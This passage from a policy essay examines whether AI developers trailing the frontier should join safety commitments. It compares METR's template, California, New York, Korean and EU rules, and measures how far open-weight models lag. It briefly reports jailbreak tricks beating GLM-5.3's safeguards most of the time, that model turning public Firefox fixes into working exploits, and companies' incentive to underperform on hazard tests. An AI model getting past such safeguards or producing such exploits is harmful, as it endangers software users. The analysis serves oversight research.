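The simplest reply is that a watchdog can hold all signatories to the same commitments while scrutinizing some more closely than others. The AI Safety Institute's method of choosing models by risk works just as well with twenty signatories as with three.

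A second reply is that watchdogs may not know in advance which companies matter. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could concentrate on large companies because the scale of a training run roughly predicted the model's abilities, but reports growing evidence that this approach to training is ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. If scale is a poor guide, test results published by trailing developers could help watchdogs decide where to look.

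Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude instead that regulators should decide which companies to cover based on their spending. But spending measures a company's size and is a poor guide to how far it is from the frontier. Their $1 billion threshold would probably cover Amazon and Microsoft, which trail the frontier, and could miss a start-up that caught up while spending less.

Thomas raises a different worry about any narrow boundary. In the body he proposes, membership determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so established companies would have an interest in drawing the line to suit themselves. A voluntary pledge has no formal votes, but limiting it to three leaders would still give them a large say in what counts as responsible behaviour for everyone behind them.

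If watchdogs read every framework with equal care, each trailing signatory leaves them less time to scrutinise the leaders. The effect is very small if they already concentrate on the riskiest models.

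## Proposals in between: lighter duties that grow with capability

A trailing developer could join a safety commitment with a few light duties and take on heavier ones as its models improved. This would answer several complaints about wide membership. A small company would spend little on risks its models are unlikely to pose, auditors would have little to read until those models became more capable, and the leaders could agree on strict terms without first persuading Samsung or Cohere.

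Such a scheme needs a rule for when the heavier duties begin. METR's template for trailing developers relies mainly on test scores. Legislators have mostly preferred the amount of computing power used in training, sometimes combined with the company's revenue.

### METR's template

Under the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, light "Pre-Frontier Measures" apply from the first day, and they are enough for as long as the company's models meet three conditions:

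1. **General ability.** The model scores below a set level on every one of several general benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The suggested levels are somewhat below the best models of early 2024. (Some trailing developers have probably passed them by now.)
2. **Hazardous ability.** The model also scores below a set level on every one of several cheap tests related to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.
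3. **Training data.** The company has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as DNA sequences. A model trained this way might be dangerous in biology even if it did badly on general tests.

METR's template leaves the cut-offs blank but lists scores for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, a test of how well a model understands laboratory procedures, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20%, its later model o1 scored 33%, and the average human expert scored 38.4%. Under the template, cut-offs should be well below the scores of both the experts and the comparison models, so a company following it would choose a figure under 20%. METR is deliberately cautious because it regards simple benchmarks as only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities.

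The company also has to forecast when its models will cross a cut-off. It measures how scores rise with training compute and extends the curve. If the curve reaches the cut-off at four times the current model's compute, and the next training run will use five times that model's compute, the company should expect its next model to cross. It has until the end of that run to prepare.

An outside auditor sees the scores and forecasts every three to six months, and the company publishes the scores whenever it releases a model. At this stage the auditor can comment but cannot block anything.

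### What happens when a condition fails

The light regime ends if a model beats the cut-off on even one benchmark. The responsible team then informs the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the company, and the "Frontier Measures" take effect immediately.

At this point the company has to investigate, but it doesn't have to stop work. It looks for tasks that the model reliably fails but that anyone with the dangerous ability could do. Its testers have to try as hard as a malicious person with a copy of the model might, which can include training the model further on harmful tasks. They repeat the tests at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times the effective compute of the last one tested.

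The template sometimes lets a company rule out a dangerous ability by showing that its model is generally no more capable than one that someone has already tested. This helps trailing developers, because a company two years behind could rely partly on tests that OpenAI or Anthropic had paid for.

At this stage, the company must write a safety case before training a more capable model. This is a reasoned argument that the next model won't cross a dangerous threshold without the right protections in place. An outside reviewer must approve the safety case, and another outside organisation audits the company's compliance every year.

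If the company can't rule out a dangerous ability, it must have the matching safeguards or halt development and deployment until it does. If the model might help with chemical or biological weapons, the company needs security that would stop most criminal hackers and disloyal employees from stealing the model. Before releasing it to customers, the company also needs filters strong enough to deny attackers meaningful help. If the model might automate AI research, the company needs security against the hacking units of major states, and a safety case even for internal use.

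In practice, the template has three levels of duty: light testing, then intensive testing, then safeguards or a halt. METR cautions that the heavier duties may not be adequate for the companies building the most advanced models. Its separate draft for those companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice.

### Compute and revenue in American law

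California's SB 53 also has two levels of duty, but it assigns them by training compute and revenue. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information about it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments.

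A company whose models are all below the compute line has none of these duties. In its findings, the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 2027 and every year after. The changes could bring in more trailing developers or fewer. The department's instructions are to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so it might recommend raising the threshold as the leaders advance. A trailing developer could then build a model as capable as today's best and still fall outside the law, a flaw the Seoul definition shares.

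New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate. Its text, as amended in 2026, sets the same two cut-offs as California's law. It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must also register with the state and share the cost of enforcement.

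The original version of the RAISE Act might have covered more developers behind the frontier. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it also set a lower threshold of $5 million in compute costs for some models derived from a larger model with similar abilities. The amended text omits this clause, which matters because copying a stronger model's abilities is one of the cheaper ways to catch up.

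A company has the full set of duties only if it exceeds both cut-offs. Samsung and IBM easily exceed the revenue cut-off, but they have no duties until they train a model above the compute cut-off. A start-up that crossed the compute cut-off while earning less than $500 million would have to publish basic information and report incidents, but wouldn't need a safety framework.

### Korea's stricter test

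South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that its safety duties for advanced models apply only if a model was trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, represents the state of the art, and is capable of widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. The developer of such a model must run a risk management programme covering the model's whole life and report safety incidents within 24 hours.

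The second test excludes trailing developers almost by definition. Even the leaders may have been exempt at first. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Naver and Samsung, the two Korean signatories of the Seoul commitments, therefore had no duties under this part of the law when it took effect. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, and fines can't exceed 30 million won (about $20,300).

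Compute may be harder to count than these laws suggest. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported the Korean government's view that no model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations, though it expected some to soon. In 2026, Thomas counted a handful of models above that threshold. Part of the difference may be timing, but developers also often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it.

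*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objects to this approach altogether. It calls compute thresholds "blunt" and prefers oversight based on performance. METR's template is closer to that idea, since it mostly relies on tests of what a model can do and uses compute only to forecast when its abilities will grow.

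### The European code and its small signatories

The European Union already has a code that developers far behind the frontier have signed. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the voluntary code gives them a convenient way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all such companies, while the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few whose models pose "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumed systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Korean figure, so the European safety duties cover developers further behind the frontier.

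The Commission lists 21 signatories of the full code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The 21 include Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve and Open Hippo, all small European firms. Their signatures matter much less for severe risks than OpenAI's, but the list doesn't show this difference and places Open Hippo next to OpenAI.

Small firms also join and leave the list. An earlier version of the European Commission page had 28 names. Eight of those are no longer listed, and one new name has been added. The eight may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or the Commission may have decided they didn't belong on it.

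A company that has no systemic-risk model and doesn't plan to build one can still sign the safety chapter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that the company should then specify which of its models the chapter will cover. A trailing developer could use this option to adopt the leaders' rules early, but it has little incentive to. The main benefit of signing is an easier way to comply with the law, and a company without a systemic-risk model has no legal safety duties.

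Four of the fourteen trailing developers that signed the Seoul commitments are on the Commission's current list: Amazon, Cohere, IBM and Microsoft.

### Equal terms in New Delhi

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at its AI summit on 19 February 2026, do not distinguish between developers by capability or size. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) names four Indian participants: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. All four had support from a government programme to develop Indian models, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere.

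Every participant made the same two promises. The first was to publish, by the next summit, anonymised statistics on how people use its AI systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. The second was to improve the testing of AI systems in languages and cultures that current tests cover poorly. An Indian start-up can do this testing about as well as OpenAI, and possibly better for Indian languages.

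Neither promise concerns thresholds for severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that child safety, national security and loss of control had all been discussed in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

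The New Delhi commitments therefore show that leading and trailing developers will sign the same text when its duties are light for everyone. They are little help in designing duties that grow with capability, because Sarvam's duties would stay the same if it trained a more capable model.

### Where only a pledge applies

| Instrument | Who takes on the lighter duties | Who must have a plan for severe risks |
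|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Those that also have revenue above $500 million |
| Korea's AI Basic Act (advanced models) | No separate lighter level | Developers of state-of-the-art models at or above 10²⁶ operations with wide potential impact |
| EU code of practice | All signatories | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
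| New Delhi commitments | All participants | Nobody |
| METR's template | Adopters whose models meet all three conditions | Adopters with a model that fails any condition |
| Seoul commitments | No separate lighter level | All signatories, on the looser reading |

Under the laws in this table, a company has no duty to plan for severe risks if its models stay below 10²⁶ operations and it sells no systemic-risk model in the EU. Naver, G42, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute are probably all in this position. If so, the Seoul commitments are the only instrument in the table that calls for them to have a safety framework. The four Indian companies haven't signed the Seoul commitments either.

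A company whose training runs keep growing will eventually cross the compute threshold, so the gap may close on its own. A voluntary pledge is more useful for developers that could reach dangerous capabilities without crossing the threshold, by using more efficient methods or training on a stronger model's outputs. This is a good reason for a pledge to use test scores, even though the laws mostly use compute.

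### Ageing benchmarks

Test scores have their own problems, most obviously that benchmarks go out of date quickly as models improve. A level that marked the frontier in early 2024 soon becomes ordinary. Once every new model passes it, the first condition no longer separates trailing developers from anyone else. The company must then either accept the heavier duties or choose a higher level, and choosing a higher level is much easier.

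A defender of the template can answer that the level is meant to stay fixed, because the danger depends on absolute ability. If many trailing developers have passed the level of early 2024, they should be running more serious tests. A false alarm isn't ruinous, because it first leads to an investigation, which a company can sometimes settle by pointing to tests of a similar model.

That seems right for the hazard tests but less convincing for the general ones. A company with a cheap, middling model would still face yearly audits, new evaluations every six months, and outside approval before each larger training run. If METR's general level now covers nearly every developer, it might be sensible to raise it and leave the hazard levels unchanged.

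### Companies that mark their own work

Under METR's template, the company chooses the benchmarks, fills in the cut-offs, runs the tests and picks the auditor. It also has a motive to test half-heartedly, since a low score keeps its duties light. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) raised similar worries about the New Delhi promises in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. They warned that the promises could become a "box-checking exercise" and called for evaluations independent of the companies. They were also wary of letting companies select their own evaluators.

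Commercial pressure slightly discourages developers from deliberately doing badly on general benchmarks, such as mathematics tests, because they advertise those scores to customers. Anyone with access to a released model can also rerun a public benchmark and compare the result with the published score. Both checks work less well for hazard tests, which few customers care about, and for models that the company uses only internally.

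The blank cut-offs are easier to fix. The signatories of a joint pledge could agree on one set of numbers and a rule that nobody may raise them without outside approval. Under the current template, a committee inside the company approves changes to the levels. The company has to publish each change and keep a record of earlier versions, so outsiders would at least see when a cut-off changed.

Compute thresholds have an advantage over benchmarks because a developer knows before training starts whether it will cross one. A benchmark gives no result until there is a model to test, and the template's forecasts only partly make up for that. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training if they will cross a threshold, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

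### Light duties that never grow

A last worry is that companies will accept the light duties and then resist the heavier ones. There is some reason for concern, because California and New York both lightened their rules before they took effect. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators responded to opposition to SB 53 by raising the revenue cut-off from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. New York's 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

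Light duties are fine for a company whose models stay weak, but dangerous if they remain light after its models become capable. METR's template handles this better than the American laws do, because a company that adopts it agrees in advance that heavier duties start automatically once its models become more capable. California would have to pass another law to reach developers below its compute threshold, and by then those developers would have products to protect and lobbyists to oppose the law.

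The company can still back out, as it can from any voluntary promise, and it may also find that it can't keep the promise. It has to halt further frontier development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting its investigation, that its security matches the model's abilities. A start-up without a security team couldn't build one in that time. The forecasts are supposed to prevent this by giving the company months of warning, but they only help if it spends money on security and testing while its models are still too weak to need either.

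## How soon trailing developers reach dangerous capability levels

A developer's lag behind the frontier determines how long it has to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Critics who expect a trailing developer's models to stay below its thresholds are in effect predicting that the lag will be very long, or that the company will drop out before it catches up. Since 2024, they have been wrong about some signatories, such as Zhipu and Amazon, which have come within roughly half a year of the frontier, and right about others, such as Inflection AI and 01.AI, which have stopped trying to compete with the leaders.

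### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure how far a model trails the frontier is to find when a leading model first scored as well on a set of tests. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for models whose weights anyone can download, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of the strongest one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because another month had passed without a better open-weight model.

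Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes similar comparisons with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate index for cyber abilities to place Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports an August 2025 result on models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards.

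Two government bodies run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from exam design that treats models as students. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question. The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), so a model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI can then look up when an American model first reached a given θ.

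| Comparison | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models against closed ones | 4 months on average, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model against closed ones | 93 days, December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model against closed ones | 177 days, December 2026 | Raschka |
| Chinese models against American ones | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
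| DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models | About 8 months, spring 2026 | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models against closed ones, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, mid-2026 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months, October 2026 | Barry |
| Models on consumer hardware against the frontier | A year or less, August 2025 | Epoch AI |

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The lag was about eight months on CAISI's benchmarks, which CAISI had committed to in advance and which included some that aren't public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a shorter lag on public tests (four to six months) than on private ones (eight to ten). Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions sometimes leak into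 training data, so public tests probably understate the lag.

It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing overall. AISI estimated that the gap in hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025, and it has since narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

More importantly, nearly all of these figures describe the best developer in each group of followers. They suggest how soon the fastest trailing developers could cross a threshold, and the others would take at least that long. A company like Naver or Cohere could easily be a year or more further behind.

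### Why the lag changes

Training a model to a given level of ability now takes much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Zhipu trained GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, with 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of its estimate for the original GPT-4. GLM-4.7 still scored higher on the index, at 145 to GPT-4's 126. Its training compute was also less than half the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold and less than a twentieth of the American and Korean one. The earlier worry that a developer might become dangerous without crossing a compute threshold therefore looks realistic.

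Trailing developers can also learn from the leaders through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This may work less well for dangerous abilities than for general ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out in summer 2026. But when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never ran code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible explanation. One plausible mechanism is that the leaders' public models refuse to write such attacks, so a developer copying them has few examples to learn from.

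Building on released weights is a bigger shortcut. If Samsung built its next model on Kimi K3.1 Pro, its lag behind the frontier could fall to a few months, even if its previous models were weak. A forecast based on a company's own training runs, like the one in METR's template, would miss this.

Other factors can widen the gap between trailing developers and the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. Because the frontier has sped up, a company that keeps its old pace now falls behind faster. Leaders can also withhold their best models from the public, which prevents followers from distilling them.

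The cost of computing power should also widen the gap, since few trailing developers can pay for the largest training runs, but the evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over a hundred times its estimate for GLM-4.7. Yet Grok 4, which came out five months earlier, scored only three points higher. Cost may matter more in future if the next advances depend on scale, but it hasn't stopped a determined developer from following closely.

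### A worked example

Biological weapons are a useful test case because it is fairly clear when leading developers added safeguards. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. OpenAI did the same in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that several companies added safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out the danger. The dates therefore mark when leading developers became unsure whether their models were dangerous, and a model may need to be somewhat more capable to be dangerous.

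Suppose, for illustration, that a trailing developer is 6, 18 or 36 months behind when the leader reaches a dangerous capability level, and that both companies improve steadily. If the trailing developer improves as fast as the leader, it reaches the same level 6, 18 or 36 months later. If it improves half as fast, it takes twice as long.

| Lag when the leader crossed | Crossing date at the frontier's rate | Crossing date at half the frontier's rate |
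|---|---|---|
| 6 months | November 2025 to January 2026 | May to July 2026 |
| 18 months | November 2026 to January 2027 | May to July 2028 |
| 36 months | May to July 2028 | May to July 2031 |

*Illustrative. The first date in each range counts from Anthropic's safeguards and the second from OpenAI's.*

The same calculation can be done in index points. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, a company 18 months behind trails by 21 points. If that company gains 7 points a year, it needs three years to reach the frontier's current level, and by then the frontier is three years ahead of it.

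A company with lag L that improves at a fraction f of the frontier's rate reaches a dangerous capability level L/f after the frontier does. Even a slow company gets there eventually unless f is zero, so the critics' claim depends on companies ceasing to improve altogether. But the timing matters for the readiness argument. A company with a six-month lag needed working tests and filters by the end of 2025, less than a year after the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. One that is 36 months behind and improving slowly could wait years.

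The first row can be compared with an actual crossing. Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index, and GLM-4.7 reached 144.6 seven months later. The margins of error overlap almost entirely, and the index measures general ability, so this doesn't establish that GLM-4.7 could help with a biological weapon. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides slightly more direct evidence. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right. The results are good evidence that Zhipu's protections were weaker, but not much evidence about what its model could do.

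### Two written triggers

A trailing developer can also be measured against triggers set in advance. METR's template has only reference scores, which indicate how it defines the frontier of early 2024. GPT-4o scored 85.7% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 76.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that its creators keep updating.

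Magic's 2024 policy requires the company to add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities to the policy if one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run. Magic must do this before it releases the model or develops it much further. The 50% threshold is almost the same as METR's reference score for coding.

At least four trailing signatories have models that would have set off Magic's trigger:

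- **Microsoft** reported about 54% for Phi-4-reasoning, a small model it released in April 2025.
- **MiniMax** reported 65% for its M1 model in June 2025.
- **Zhipu** must have passed it comfortably. GLM-4.7 is about 15 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index, which is about a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace.
- **Amazon** must have passed it too, since its Ergo model matches the general score of a frontier model from June 2026.

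The Microsoft and MiniMax scores come from later sets of LiveCodeBench problems than METR's reference score, so the comparison is approximate. The last two entries are inferences from general ability, which is a reasonable guide for a test this easy by current standards.

The remaining developers have probably also passed these levels if they are still seriously training general models. Epoch AI's result on consumer hardware implies that by mid-2025 a model running on a single graphics card could match the frontier of mid-2024. The result seems to have held up since. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026 with only 35 billion parameters, scored slightly above Claude Opus 4, which was released nine months earlier.

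It is harder to establish whether Magic has passed its own trigger, because the company runs the test at the end of its training runs and outsiders learn the result only if it tells them.

Passing either trigger only requires a company to start examining the model properly, and doesn't mean the model is dangerous. The duties that critics call idle would therefore already apply to several trailing signatories if they had adopted either document.

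### What became of the fourteen

Zhipu has closed the gap. CAISI judged that its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of a Claude model released four months earlier. Zhipu had claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than a particular Claude model, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than that model on a private software test. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the level at which California and New York require a safety framework.

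Amazon caught up later, from a very different starting point and with far more money. It published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. Raschka ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models and places it about six months behind the best closed models. Both companies are now fast followers, as defined here.

MiniMax may still be only months behind the frontier, but its position is less certain than Zhipu's. Artificial Analysis ranked its M2 model first among open-weight models in October 2025, so it was a fast follower at least for a while. By mid-2026, AISI was choosing Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models as the most likely open-weight leaders in hacking, and Moonshot has since taken the overall lead.

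Two companies stopped trying to build frontier models. Inflection AI had said in March 2024 that its latest model came close to GPT-4. By that November, its new chief executive, Sean White, was saying it would no longer compete to build the next generation of models, and the company turned to selling AI tools to businesses. 01.AI gave up training very large models in early 2025 and began building business products on DeepSeek's models. The critics were right about these two companies, since any thresholds they might have adopted would probably never have been triggered.

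However, a company that builds on DeepSeek's weights, as 01.AI does, can still offer customers a highly capable model. Its duties under a framework might then concern how it deploys other developers' models, which the Seoul text covers only vaguely.

Most of the others seem to have stayed behind the frontier. Raschka puts Ergo ahead of every other American open-weight model, so Nvidia's and IBM's must trail the frontier by more than six months. The Technology Innovation Institute's open models are behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cohere, G42, Naver and Samsung are probably further back, though their exact lags are unknown. Microsoft began showing its own large models in 2025 but still relied mainly on OpenAI's. Outsiders have had little chance to evaluate Magic.

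This mixed record slightly favors wide membership, because it would have been hard to pick the right companies in advance. By its own account, Inflection AI was near the frontier two months before the Seoul summit, but it soon stopped building frontier models. Few people would have predicted that Zhipu would overtake every other open-weight developer. A host that wanted to invite only future fast followers could reasonably have picked Amazon for its budget, but by that measure it would also have picked Samsung and IBM.

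### The marginal risk of a late crossing

A trailing developer's model can add risk even if it reaches a dangerous capability level after stronger models are already on sale. Those stronger models may have good safeguards, and marginal risk depends on the best model without safeguards that an attacker can get.

For a distant developer that keeps its weights private, the critic is mostly right. Suppose that in 2027 Naver sold access to a model with the general ability of Claude Opus 4, and that its filters were poor. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, whose weights anyone can download, had already scored higher by July 2025. An attacker would have little reason to trick Naver's filters when they could run Qwen3, or something much better, unmonitored on rented computers. Naver could also monitor its users and withdraw the model, which Alibaba can't do with downloaded copies of Qwen3.

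There are exceptions even here, such as a model trained specifically on biological data. Models with the same score on a general index can also differ in their biology skills, so the claim that people can already download a model with this capability is an assumption until somebody tests it.

The reply does not hold for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of capability, and in hacking that model came from Zhipu. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Zhipu released its open-weight model, GLM-5.3, in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say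 that GLM-5.3 has similar strengths to Mythos Preview and no meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this conclusion. Other testers rate GLM-5.3's ability a little lower. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months, which would put it level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leading models.

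Even so, GLM-5.3 is good enough to do damage. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes that the maker of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 of computing each. A victim would only have had to open a web page.

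Zhipu took precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks of testing and gave early access only to selected security partners. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, wrote that Zhipu had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Zhipu also argued, fairly, that small security teams and open-source developers deserve good defensive tools. But, as AISI points out, once a developer publishes weights, it permanently loses the ability to screen requests and monitor use.

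Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but, as of June 2026, had not published a framework. It therefore had no written threshold of its own to govern the release of a model that its American rival considered dangerous enough to restrict. A commitment limited to the leading developers of 2024 would not have covered Zhipu.

Later open-weight models that are only as capable as GLM-5.3 will add less risk, because GLM-5.3 is already out. They may still add some if they are cheaper or smaller. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far. And someone who can run a model on a home computer doesn't need to rent hardware from a company that might notice suspicious activity.

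Delay has some value. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone else has the same tools. Those fixes take time to reach users, as the Firefox result shows. The value of a few extra months is less obvious for biological weapons, because defenses such as better vaccines or stricter checks on DNA orders take years.

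Each developer's marginal risk also depends on what the others do. If Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek each release a dangerous model because the other two are about to, each can truthfully claim to have added very little risk, even though together they have made a dangerous capability public. A shared commitment could prevent this only if all three joined and kept to it, and of the three, only Zhipu has signed.

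## What the trailing signatories' frameworks bind them to

Unlike Zhipu, seven of the fourteen trailing signatories have published a safety framework. Three of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, have the money to match the leaders. The other four, G42, Naver, Cohere and Magic, are a better test of what wide membership adds, because they are the most obvious companies to leave off a narrower list.

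G42 and Magic set capability thresholds, as the leading developers do. Cohere and Naver concentrate on the products they sell now, and neither names a capability level at which it must do more. None of the four frameworks sets a penalty for breaking its promises. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, but probably none of these four has trained a model large enough for that law to apply.

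### Thresholds at G42 and Magic

G42 launched its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*). The company monitors its models for two dangers, help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. It lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions.

A model reaches the biological threshold that METR quotes if it enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. Anthropic's threshold is similar and concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds".

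A model that reaches a threshold needs "substantially enhanced safeguards". G42 sets out four levels of protection against misuse and four levels of security against theft. At the lowest security level, a model is harmless enough for G42 to consider releasing it as open source. At the third level, G42 must encrypt the model and require more than one person to authorise access. A Frontier AI Governance Board of senior executives oversees these measures, and outside auditors are supposed to check compliance every year.

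The thresholds are vague, however. G42 doesn't specify which test result would show that a beginner could now build a weapon. Stelling and colleagues found that the framework describes the first three levels of misuse protection in detail but not the fourth. Timing may explain some of this, since G42 planned to spend the first six months setting up its governance and defining the capabilities.

Magic's policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help, and "potentially" biological weapons. Its biological threshold is met when the model could help a non-expert make "a viable pandemic agent" or an expert make a new biological threat. That is a higher threshold than G42's, because many biological weapons could not start a pandemic.

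A Magic model at one of these levels would need "strong mitigations", but the company calls the levels "illustrative" and has promised to work out the detailed tests once a model passes its coding trigger. Magic's board must approve any change to the benchmarks, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety.

### Current products at Cohere and Naver

Cohere sorts risks into malicious use, such as writing malware or child abuse material, and harm from ordinary use, such as discriminatory summaries of CVs. Its "bright line" for release is that a new model must show "no significant regressions" compared with the models it has already launched, rather than a threshold for catastrophic abilities. The chief scientist makes the final decision, and an independent firm tries to break into the system before significant releases.

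This line sets a threshold relative to Cohere's own earlier models. It would stop a new model that discriminated more than the last one, but probably not one that was simply more capable. For example, a new model might refuse malware requests as often as its predecessor but write far more effective malware when a user gets past the refusals. Cohere could launch this more dangerous model because nothing had regressed.

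Naver's case is more complicated because the company has changed its approach. Naver (2024) covered the risks of loss of control, defined as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, such as making biochemical weapons. It sorted systems by their purpose and their need for guardrails. The instruction for a special-purpose system with a high need was "Do not deploy".

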